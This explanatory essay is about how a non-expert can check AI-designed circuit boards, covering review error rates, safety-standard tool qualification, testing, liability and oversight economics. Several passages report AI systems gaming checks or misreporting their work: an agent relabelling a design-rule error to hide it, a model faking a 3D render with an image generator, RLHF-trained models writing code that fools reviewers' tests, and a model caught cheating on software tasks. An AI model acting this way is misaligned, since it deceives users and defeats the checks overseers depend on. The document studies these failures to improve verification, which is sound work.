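The case for AI review is strong even though its detection rate on boards is unknown. An AI reviewer can compare every part with its datasheet, which few engineers have time to do. If it starts each review afresh, a long run of sound designs can't make it careless, as it might a person.

AI review is also cheap. The software reviews that Kaddour and colleagues ran cost $0.23 each, or $0.52 when the AI was told to look for bugs. An engineer's $1,500 review was not worth buying for the gardener's $200 order, but a $1 AI review might be. If 10% of designs are faulty and the reviewer catches half of them, it prevents an average loss of $10 per order.

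Ur Rehman argues that an AI working with an engineer should be compared with the review most boards get now, from one tired person under time pressure. That comparison is fair for a company, but the gardener would have the AI without the engineer. Ur Rehman also warns that a bad AI reviewer is worse than none because somebody then has to review its findings.

The easiest response to a finding is to ask the design agent for a correction. Whether this helps depends largely on the reviewer's false-alarm rate. Suppose ten designs in a hundred are faulty, and the agent repairs 70% of the faulty designs that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer had Claude Haiku 5.5's error rates, about three faulty designs would remain. The agent would also make needless changes to one or two sound designs, but even if it ruined them all, fewer than five designs would be faulty.

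With GPT-4.1's error rates, about three faulty designs would again remain, but the agent would needlessly change 53 sound ones. If more than 13% of those changes broke something, the gardener would have more faulty designs than with no review. These error rates come from chip code and the repair rate is an assumption, but the danger is realistic because agents have struggled to repair diagnosed faults and to change a working chip design without breaking it.

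The gardener should therefore ask for evidence before asking for a correction. AllSpice says that each DRCY finding cites the relevant page or table of the datasheet. In one of its examples, the tool reported that a designer had swapped two pins of a microcontroller, PB29 and PB30. The gardener could compare the function listed for PB29 in the datasheet with the name on the wire in the schematic, without knowing what either function does. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), a contributed article from a company in the field, likewise says that an engineer must be able to trace every AI conclusion back to the schematic and the parts list.

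A layperson can also check arithmetic. In AllSpice's other example, the feedback resistors of a regulator labelled 1.8 volts would have produced a different voltage. The gardener could find the reference voltage in the datasheet and the resistor values in the schematic, then redo the calculation. This would catch an invented number or a mistake in the division, but the gardener still wouldn't know whether the reviewer had chosen the right formula or whether 1.8 volts was the right voltage for the sensor.

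The gardener will still be unable to check some findings, but an engineer can often check a specific one inexpensively. Answering "Does this chip reset when pin 7 is low, and does the drawing hold pin 7 low?" might take an engineer ten minutes, or about $17 at $100 an hour. That would settle only the one point, but a general review of the board could take hours.

A review with no findings gives the gardener nothing to follow up, and it can mean either that the design is sound or that the reviewer lacked information. The gardener can at least ask the reviewer which datasheets it read, which parts it could not check, and what it assumed about the sensor's surroundings. If it assumed the sensor would be in a dry room, the gardener has found a fault that no datasheet mentions.

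## How should review be organised when the delegator cannot check?

Engineers who design car electronics also depend on software, such as compilers and simulators, that may contain mistakes they would never find by reading its code. Safety standards require the company to work out what would happen if a tool went wrong and whether a later step would catch the error, rather than expecting engineers to inspect the code. The gardener can apply the same reasoning to an AI agent.

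### Rating a tool by who would catch its mistakes

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives a tool two ratings, which Iskande explains in *ISO 26262 Essentials*. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither put a safety-related fault into the product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that its process would prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

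| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no further evidence. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company must qualify the tool, that is, show that it is fit for its job. The company can point to earlier use in comparable projects, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, test it, or show that the supplier followed a safety standard. The choice depends on the TCL and on how dangerous a failure of the finished product would be.

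Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* stresses that the level describes how the tool is used as well as the tool itself. An agent that designs circuits can introduce faults, so it is TI2 for every user. A company whose engineers compare every connection with the datasheets and test the result might justify TD1, and therefore TCL1. The gardener would catch very little, and so would have to choose TD3 and TCL3, even though the AI and its error rate are the same.

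In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch report that listing what could be wrong with a tool's output took less effort than listing what could go wrong inside the tool. They had evaluated all the development tools for one car supplier's product family. One of their examples is a program that compresses files for release and could corrupt them. The company can detect the damage by unpacking the archive and comparing the contents with the originals, without studying the program. Nobody can fully list an AI model's internal steps, so starting from the output is probably the only practical approach there.

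In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, NVIDIA engineers Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) apply the ratings to an AI system that checks software requirements. They rate it TI2 because it could hide an error, but TD1 because they expect other safeguards and later work to catch what it misses. Together, these ratings would make it TCL1. The AI cannot edit the requirements, and its findings must not be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. This is the company's own rating, and Siemens warns that detection ratings are subjective. An overly generous TD1 could exempt a company from the tests that would expose a weak reviewer.

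Under DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware, a team first lists its tools and checks whether another part of the process verifies each tool's output (Lange, Reeve and Wiltgen, *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254 Programs?*, 2021). If so, the team only has to document this. If not, the team considers how critical the hardware is, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Only design tools at levels A to C and verification tools at levels A and B may need qualification. A team that uses a code generator at level A can avoid qualifying it by reviewing the code, simulating it and testing it on the real hardware.

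The US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) that the independent check should completely cover the errors that the tool could introduce or fail to detect. A quick look at the output is not enough. A design tool's good record can fill gaps in the evidence from this check but cannot replace it. That limit makes sense for AI agents too, because developers often replace the models behind them within months. Siemens likewise rejects claims that a certificate for one version of a tool covers all future versions.

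Neither standard applies to a greenhouse sensor, but both suggest checking the particular board an AI agent has designed. This is much easier than showing that the agent designs every board correctly.

Safety specialists are already adapting these rules to AI. Slotosch, in *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design*, argues that the existing ISO 26262 rules can cover AI agents used as development tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Slotosch's *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (2025) proposes a more radical arrangement in which AI tools do most of the design and review, conventional tests check their work, and people rarely intervene. He describes the idea as mainly theoretical.

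The amount of checking should depend on what a mistake would do. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose rating each use of AI by its impact and its autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI works alone while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. The gardener's agent is in practice fully autonomous, even though nothing happens until the gardener places an order, because someone who can't recognise an error can't step in. Architecture 2.0's *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a textbook chapter on AI-assisted chip design, adds that more evidence should be required when a decision is harder to undo or a mistake could spread further. Five boards for one greenhouse therefore need much less evidence than a thousand for sale.

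### Before the AI draws anything

The gardener's most useful contribution is the first step, writing down what the board has to do and how to tell whether it does it. Anyone can turn "long battery life", which is too vague to test, into a requirement with a pass mark.

| Wish | Pass mark | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Long battery life | A year on two AA cells, with a reading every 15 minutes | Average current over a day is at most 0.25 milliamps |
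| Reaches the house | At least 95 of the day's 96 readings arrive | Count them with the greenhouse door shut |
| Accurate | Within 0.5°C of a good thermometer | Compare them in a fridge, a living room and a warm greenhouse |
| Withstands damp | Passes the other tests after 30 days in the greenhouse | Repeat the tests |

This table is also the test plan for the finished board. The gardener should write it before the design exists, because an AI that writes the tests afterwards may choose ones its design will pass. Someone who already has five new boards also has a reason to lower the standard, for example by accepting eight months of battery life.

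Clear requirements mainly prevent validation faults, where the board works as designed but doesn't suit its owner. The FAA calls correct and complete requirements the cornerstone of its process. For the two most critical levels of hardware, it also asks for requirements that cover abnormal conditions. A layperson can think of many of these, such as a battery inserted backwards, temperatures below freezing, or someone spraying the board with a hose. The AI can turn each one into a technical requirement and suggest others the gardener wouldn't think of.

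The gardener should then ask the agent to list its assumptions, once before it draws the schematic and again when it has finished. Electronic Specifier recommends that every AI-generated schematic come with named assumptions, open issues and key risks. Wherever possible, the agent should state its assumptions in terms of how the device will be used, such as "the phone stays within ten metres" or "the case keeps the board dry", because the gardener can correct these without help. Other assumptions have to go to an expert, such as whether a software-controlled switch that powers part of the board is on or off before the software starts.

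The agent may also leave out an assumption it failed to notice. Predictable Designs complains that in years of use, AI has never pointed out a blind spot in the business. That is one user's experience, and asking directly for blind spots may work better. Wildmoser and colleagues describe a more systematic search, in which engineers apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of a tool's output. Applying "too few" to the parts around a relay might lead the agent to the missing diode. The gardener can request such a search but can't tell whether the answers are right.

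### Familiar circuits and a source for every connection

Where possible, the agent should build the board from circuits that already work, such as a radio module with its own antenna and the sensor manufacturer's recommended circuit. This avoids many faults in the small supporting components around each chip. In *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026), four models each generated schematics for 20 embedded circuits, five times per circuit. A human grader failed 115 of the 400 schematics, and in 59% of those failures a supporting component was missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type.

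The failure rate also rose with the number of components (correlation 0.86). Larger circuits were more complicated in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that removing parts prevents faults, but using a ready-made module does leave the AI fewer decisions to get wrong.

A circuit that works in one product can still fail in another. The FAA lists the risks of reusing commercial design blocks in chips, including poor documentation, incorrect integration and a use the supplier did not intend. The same applies to boards. A regulator that draws 5 milliamps when idle is fine in a USB-powered desk gadget, but would empty the gardener's AA cells in about three weeks. The gardener can ask where each circuit comes from and how its original conditions differ from those in the greenhouse. A better test is to buy the radio and sensor modules, connect them with loose wires and leave them in the greenhouse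 for a week.

For each connection, the agent should then cite the supporting datasheet page and quote the relevant words. This can reveal swapped pins, a reset signal with the wrong polarity, or a datasheet for the wrong version of a chip. Electronic Specifier points out that parts in one family may have different pin arrangements, distinguished only by the letters at the end of the part number. A layperson can compare those letters in the datasheet, the schematic and the shopping list.

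This takes patience more than expertise. In King and colleagues' test, the reference circuit for a sensor with a long-range radio had 108 connected pins. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about three and a half hours. Checking a random thirty would be much less useful, since a board with eight wrong pins would still have almost a 7% chance of passing.

A list of connections can't show that a part is missing, so the gardener also needs a list of every external component the datasheets require or recommend, with its location in the schematic. Any component without a location is worth asking an expert about.

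### Checks on the finished files

The gardener can run KiCad's electrical and design rule checks (ERC and DRC) for free to find unconnected pins, short circuits and tracks too close together for the factory to make. The gardener should run them personally, using the factory's published limits, and ask the agent to list every rule it changed and every warning it excluded. That makes it harder for an agent to hide an error by relabelling it, as Claude Code did at Samsung. Violations can also be false alarms, as the 121 on the GigaShield were, so someone who understands them should look at any unexplained ones before the agent tries to repair anything.

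An AI review comes next, preferably by a different model in a new conversation. It can find many conflicts between the schematic and the datasheets. The reviewer should get the requirements, design files and datasheets, but not the design agent's explanation of why the design is correct. Like NVIDIA's reviewer, it should report problems without editing the design.

The gardener can afford fewer false alarms than NVIDIA. Di Miscio and Saracino tune their reviewer to miss as few faults as possible and accept more false alarms in return, because another look by an engineer costs little compared with a hidden defect. The gardener would have to hire that engineer, and at $17 for a ten-minute question, twenty false alarms would cost $340, more than the boards. The gardener should first discard any objection that the datasheet clearly contradicts, then have the engineer look at the most serious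 of the rest. The engineer may also need to look at any parts the reviewer could not check.

### Where should the expert's hours go?

An engineer should spend each hour where it prevents the largest expected loss. For a given part of the design, the loss prevented per hour is

(chance of a fault × loss it would cause × chance of finding it) / hours of review

Suppose a small company is preparing a battery-powered product. Its charger has a 20% chance of a fault that would cost $30,000, and a three-hour review by an engineer would find 70% of such faults. The review prevents an average loss of 0.20 × $30,000 × 0.70 = $4,200, or $1,400 per hour of review. The table compares the charger with some other parts.

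| Part of the design | Chance of a fault | Loss | Chance of finding it | Hours | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reset pin | 3% | $30,000 | 95% | 0.25 | $3,420 |
| Charger | 20% | $30,000 | 70% | 3 | $1,400 |
| Antenna layout | 15% | $30,000 | 40% | 2 | $900 |
| Indicator light | 5% | $2,000 | 90% | 1 | $90 |

The charger is the riskiest part, but the reset pin comes first because checking it takes only fifteen minutes. At $100 an hour, reviewing the indicator light would cost slightly more than it saves. Architecture 2.0 uses a similar measure, the confidence gained from a check divided by its cost, but as a prompt for discussion rather than a precise calculation.

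The first hour of a review usually finds more than the last. If the engineer has the same chance of finding a remaining charger fault in each hour, the first hour prevents a loss of about $1,980 and the third about $890. Even the eighth hour, which prevents a loss of about $120, would be worth more than an hour spent reviewing the indicator light. Returns may fall faster than this, because some faults can't be found by reading.

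The fault rates are guesses, but published tests can improve them. In tests by Zou and colleagues, schematics for battery management and motor control passed much less often than digital circuits. In tests by King and colleagues, four models failed to design a lithium-battery charger correctly in 7 of 20 attempts, though the best model succeeded in all five of its attempts. Even if the charger's chance of a fault were 2% rather than the estimated 20%, each hour of review would prevent an average loss of $140, which is more than the engineer's hourly rate of $100. The antenna layout would then be reviewed first.

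For the gardener, the same calculation gives a very different answer. If a charger fault would only waste a $200 order, three hours of review would prevent about $9 in expected losses per hour. But that figure leaves out the risk of fire from a bad lithium charger. The best solution is to leave the charger out and run the sensor on AA cells. A product that needs a rechargeable battery could use a ready-made, certified charger.

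An engineer can catch faults that the earlier steps miss, such as a part that will overheat or a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the gardener supplies the requirements, assumptions, datasheet sources and unresolved findings in advance, the engineer can spend more of the paid time checking the design. Otherwise, the engineer may spend the first hour working out what the board is for.

### The first boards

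Some faults appear only on a real board, so the first order should be small. The gardener might buy the factory's minimum of five and assemble two. When a board is first powered on, a bench supply with a current limit can prevent a short circuit from burning parts. Someone at a local hobbyist workshop could probably help with this step.

Two boards also help to locate a fault. If one works and the other doesn't, the likely cause is a bad solder joint or component. If both fail in the same way, the most likely cause is the design. For example, if each board had an independent 10% chance of an assembly fault, both would have one only 1% of the time. This reasoning is weaker if a factory assembled both boards, because it may have fitted the same part backwards on each.

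The gardener can then run the tests from the original plan, with help for the current measurement. These tests can catch faults that no reviewer thought of, if the faults appear under the test conditions, but they can't show that the board will survive five damp winters. If a test fails, the gardener should not order again until someone has found the cause. The gardener can at least ask the engineer a specific question, such as why the board draws 0.9 milliamps instead of 0.25.

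### Tools that limit what can go wrong

This workflow is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to know the temperature in a greenhouse. Some design tools reduce the work by restricting what the user or the AI can do.

In pcbGPT, the AI writes each circuit in a restricted form of Python and can choose components only from the KiCad library. If the AI uses a pin that a chip doesn't have, the program rejects the circuit and lists the valid pins. A separate tool extracts wiring instructions from the datasheet. If the extraction fails, the tool reports the component as unavailable so that the AI can look for another instead of inventing the details. The finished circuit then goes through an electrical rules check (ERC), and another AI agent reviews it for faults such as missing support components and swapped connections.

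The best model King and colleagues tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, produced a correct schematic in 90% of attempts. It passed every basic and easy task but succeeded in only 72% of attempts at the hard ones. On one hard task, a long-range radio sensor close to what the gardener needs, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in all five attempts, the second-best model in one, and the other two in none. Restrictions on the design therefore did not make up for a weak model.

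A program scored the circuits by comparing them with reference designs, and a human grader agreed with it in 97.5% of cases. In all ten disagreements, the program rejected a circuit that the grader accepted, so the scores slightly understate success.

These tests don't show what an untrained user would achieve. People who knew hardware wrote the prompts, which specified the connections each circuit had to provide and often named particular components. King and colleagues hope to help people without electrical engineering training, but expect a hardware-literate person to review every schematic. They also found that the stronger models' remaining errors tended to be subtler, such as wrong component values, which a novice is less likely to notice.

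Earlier research systems gave users less freedom and simpler tasks. King and colleagues mention AutoFritz, which suggests additions to a circuit as the user draws it, and Trigger-Action Circuits, which generates a circuit from a description of what it should do. Anderson, Grossman and Fitzmaurice introduced Trigger-Action Circuits in 2017 and tested it with users. It helped them avoid common problems and finish their circuits faster than with conventional methods. This is better evidence about novices than pcbGPT's scores, although the circuits used ordinary hobby components and the participants were not ordering a custom board.

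Plug-in modules remove most of the wiring decisions. SparkFun's Qwiic system joins sensors to a controller with four-wire plugs that fit only one way round, so the user can't swap power and data. A sensor made this way would be bulkier than a custom board, and could still fail because of damp, poor radio range or bad software, but the manufacturers have already built and sold each module. For a single greenhouse, the best response to the verification gap may be to use these modules instead of designing a board.

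### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Engineers follow many of these steps because experience has taught them to, not because a trial has measured the benefit.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Requirements and pass marks | Professional custom, including aviation guidance |
| List of assumptions | Professional custom |
| Familiar circuits | Custom, plus the higher failure rate of larger circuits |
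| Datasheet sources | Custom |
| ERC and DRC | Reliable for the faults in their rules, but their share of all board faults is unknown |
| Independent AI review | Measured detection rates for short chip code, not for boards |
| Expert review | Measured benefits in software inspections, but not for a few hours on an AI-designed board |
| Prototype tests | Direct measurement of the boards |

Designers of aircraft electronics, which have to be extremely reliable, have used written requirements and independent checks for decades. That long use is still some evidence that the methods help. But the designers use them together, along with a great deal of testing, so we can't tell from their record how much a list of assumptions alone would help a gardener.

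A trial could measure this by giving the workflow to half of a group of novices, letting the others order AI-designed boards as usual, and having engineers test all the boards. With a hundred boards in each group, the trial would probably detect a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15%. Until someone runs such a trial, a gardener with limited time should prioritise the pass marks, ready-made modules and prototype tests. The pass marks take almost no time to set, and without them the prototype tests have no clear standard.

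### Who answers for the design?

An engineer hired for three hours to check a charger does not become responsible for the whole board. In the United States, licensed professional engineers take responsibility for the designs they sign and seal, even if the drawings were made with software. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying requires them to be in "responsible charge", which it defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that someone else prepared outside their direction and control.

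The society's Board of Ethical Review has applied these principles to AI. In Case 24-02, an engineer used AI drafting software for design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The documents lacked important safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI.

An engineer hired at the last minute to approve a finished AI design can't responsibly do so after a quick look, and may need to redo many of the calculations. If a project needs an engineer's approval, the engineer should be involved from the requirements stage onwards.

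Many capable electronics designers have no licence, partly because most US states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. A private customer may therefore get an expert opinion rather than a sealed design. The customer should ask for a written note of the file version, the parts of the design the engineer reviewed, the requirements used, and anything left out. Siemens advises buyers of certified design tools to look for disclaimers that pass responsibility back to the customer, and anyone who relies on an AI design service should do the same.

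A delegator should not proceed without a competent engineer if a failure could injure someone or start a fire, or if other people will rely on the device for their safety. That covers most work with mains electricity, lithium-battery chargers, medical devices and vehicle controls. The same applies when the law requires professional approval, or when a serious fault could pass every test the delegator can safely run. Products for sale also need someone who knows which safety and radio rules apply.

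The greenhouse sensor avoids these dangers as long as it runs on AA cells and only reports the temperature. If the gardener asks the agent to add a relay that switches on a mains heater, two tracks placed slightly too close together could put mains voltage on a damp metal case. The gardener should then hire an engineer or control the heater with a certified plug-in thermostat instead.

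## Will better models close the gap?

Most of this checking would be unnecessary if AI designs were almost always right. Models have improved very quickly at practical work and may continue to. If they made fewer mistakes, the gardener still couldn't tell a good design from a bad one, but this could do much less harm.

### How fast is practical work improving?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields that include architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

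In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The number of projects done acceptably thus rose from 6 to 99 in about a year. Better tools and larger budgets probably account for some of the increase. The Center for AI Safety, for example, let agents work for up to 24 hours to get the Fable 5 result and had a second agent criticise their work along the way.

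The odds of success rose from 6 successes per 234 failures to 99 per 141, a factor of 27. The same increase over another year would bring the success rate to about 95%. One year of results is a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining projects may be harder, but 95% no longer seems far-fetched. The index could not measure progress much beyond that, because its evaluators agree with each other only a little over 94% of the time. It would be hard to distinguish a 95% success rate from 99%, although the error rate is five times as high at 95%.

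The index also leaves out some of what makes the gardener's order difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve physical work, conversation with the client, or results that take time to judge. The greenhouse sensor involves all three, since someone has to build it, the agent has to ask about the greenhouse, and the battery has to last a year.

Tests at a single workplace also show fast but incomplete progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models earned 65% of the marks on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt. But none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. An employer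 can still use work that earns 65% of the marks, because someone there can see what is missing.

### How do people rely on engineers?

People already depend on work they can't check. A client who hires an engineer rarely reads the schematic. Quilter estimates that most first versions fail, so the client relies on the engineer to test the board, find the faults and revise the design until it works. An AI agent that delivers files and leaves the testing to the gardener offers much less, even if its files are as good as the engineer's.

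A licence gives the client some evidence of competence, because a licensed engineer has passed examinations and worked under supervision. The examinations can be short because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can calculate how hot a regulator will get can usually also read its pin table. AI abilities are harder to predict from a sample of tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took professionals longer, yet failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. An AI that passed an engineering exam might still fail at a task that no examiner would think to test.

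Liability gives engineers a reason to be careful, since they or their firms may have to pay if a negligent design causes damage. General-purpose AI services usually don't promise to pay for such damage. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies to start selling that promise under the name "Liability-as-a-Service".

The gardener could also infer something about a service's quality from the price of its guarantee. Suppose a design service promises to refund the $200 cost of any board that doesn't work. If 2% of its boards fail, the promise costs it $4 an order, but if 20% fail, it costs $40. A service that charges only $5 for the guarantee therefore probably has a low failure rate. But the service pays only for failures that customers notice. If they notice one in five, the service with the 20% failure rate pays out $8 an order and can offer a cheap guarantee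 too.

Reputation and track record are the other usual grounds for trust. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. If a designer had done 89 comparable jobs without a bad one, a client could be 95% confident that the designer's error rate was below about 3.3%. One dissatisfied client also matters to a freelancer's income, while one gardener's failed board hardly affects an AI company.

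An AI model could build a far better record than a human designer, because thousands of people can use it on the same day. Thirty thousand independent designs without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about one in 10,000, which no human designer could demonstrate in a lifetime. But someone would have to test the boards and collect the results before a new model replaced the old one. If the model misreads a popular chip's datasheet, every customer who needs that chip may get the same fault, although one correction could then help them all.

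None of these grounds for trust requires a human designer. A company could build and test its AI's boards, publish the failure rate and pay for the damage when one fails. The gardener could then rely on an AI design for much the same reasons clients rely on engineers. At present, a gardener who orders directly from an AI agent has very little to rely on except high test scores.

### Why a lower error rate may not be enough

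People who get better tools tend to attempt more. Suppose an AI gets each decision right 99.8% of the time, so a board with 50 independent decisions works in 90% of cases. A model with a tenth of the error rate would raise that to 99%. But if the gardener then asks for a complete irrigation system with 500 decisions, the chance that it works is again 90%, and a failure could flood the greenhouse.

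AI can also produce more designs than people can check. Suppose an engineer can review 20 designs a month and catches 80% of the faulty ones. AI raises the number of designs from 20 to 200 a month and cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. The engineer can now review only a tenth of them, so the share of all designs with an undetected fault rises from 2% to 4.6%. To keep it at 2%, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about 2.2%.

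Reviewers' attention fades when faults become rare, and the remaining faults may also be harder to see. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still falls well short of people in parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly through simple errors or invented facts. He finds the remaining weaknesses harder to describe, and a delegator would probably find them harder to notice.

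The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge opened the files in professional software and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted it until it accepted about as many of four older models' projects as people did, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | People accepted | AI judge accepted | Least possible share of the judge's acceptances that people rejected |
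|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 56% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress. But a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering the model. Anyone could have seen the difference by opening the 3D file, but a client without the software would have had only the picture.

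### When producing becomes cheaper than checking

The economic model that Murray summarised for MIT Sloan describes this problem for a whole economy. Catalini and colleagues number all tasks from 0 to 1, in order of how hard they are to automate. For task i, the two costs are:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Firms use AI for a task if automating it costs less than the wage, w, and they can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a budget, B. K is the available computing power and knowledge, t is the time before a mistake is noticed, and S is the checker's experience.

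More computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of checking them. Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks cheaply enough, people can afford to check 30%, and 25% meet both conditions. Firms then have a reason to use AI for another 15% of tasks that people can't afford to check. If doubling computing power lets AI do 80% of tasks while people can still afford to check only 30%, the share that AI can do but people can't afford to check rises to at least 50%.

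The paper calls the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because a firm that skips the checks keeps the savings while other people bear much of the damage. The size of the harm is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people verify, and τ measures how well the AI's work matches what people want. This is close to the formula for escaped errors, e(1 − d), multiplied by the amount of work. The paper's formula optimistically assumes that verified work contains no faults.

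The model also predicts that checking will become more expensive. People gain experience from routine work or deliberate practice and lose it over time, so if they do half as much of both, their experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. This result assumes a fixed wage. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience, which makes a more experienced checker cost more per task instead of less.

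A more important assumption is that more computing power lets AI do more tasks but does not make it more accurate. In the model, only human oversight brings the AI's work closer to what people want, and the match worsens as the gap widens. Someone who expects better models to make fewer mistakes without more human oversight would reject this assumption. The paper does not fit its equations to data, so it can't settle the disagreement. It is more useful for explaining why firms may skip checks even when skipping them is bad for everyone else.

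It also suggests remedies. Strict liability would make firms willing to spend more on checking, which raises B. Simulated practice would raise S. Better tests would shorten t, sometimes greatly in hardware. Measuring the sensor's current for four hours instead of waiting a year for the battery to run out cuts t by a factor of about 2,000. Making formal proofs easier to produce can do something similar for software. The model's gloomier predictions may therefore apply less to engineering than to fields such as business strategy, where people can only wait for the results.

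### What if training rewards convincing mistakes?

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. This works well when the raters can recognise good work.

When raters can't fully check the work, training on their approval can raise approval by making errors either rarer or harder to detect. If raters never reject sound work, they approve a share 1 − e × d of all work, where e is the error rate and d is the detection rate. With an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 50%, they approve 95%. Halving either rate raises approval to 97.5%, so the training rewards both changes equally. But halving the error rate cuts the share of work with an undetected error from 5% to 2.5%, while halving the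 detection rate raises it to 7.5%.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without telling the models to deceive anyone. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward specific to that task and one with a general reward based on users' preferences. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

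| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. For programs, the reviewers' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote more tests. The trained model had learned to write tangled programs that passed the sort of simple tests reviewers use. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the reviewer's first test.

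Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The model did not learn directly from human ratings, so the danger comes from weak checks of any kind, including automatic ones. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often.

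Those models were tiny by current standards, and the reviewers had little time. Later work suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved models' mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. That result shows that a more capable model isn't always more honest, though it doesn't show that training on approval caused the cheating.

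A developer who trained a circuit-design model on gardeners' approval would therefore reward neat pictures and confident explanations. Rewarding boards that work in simulation or on the bench would be much better. Even then, the model could learn to produce designs with faults that the tests miss. If nobody tests the boards in damp air, a design that corrodes earns the same reward as one that doesn't.

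### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that help people, or weaker AI models, supervise systems that know more than they do. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument.

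Carro and colleagues tested this on people without expertise in the subject. Across their human experiments, they collected 507 judgements on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and the statement it argued for was false half the time.

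The share of judges who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a session with the single adviser. The debate percentages would fit a group of 92 judges, with 38 correct before and 53 after. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but with a group that size, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so these judges may still have done little better than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges was more accurate, at 65.3%.

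Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. A company therefore could not assume that debate would help a cheap AI judge as much as it helps a person.

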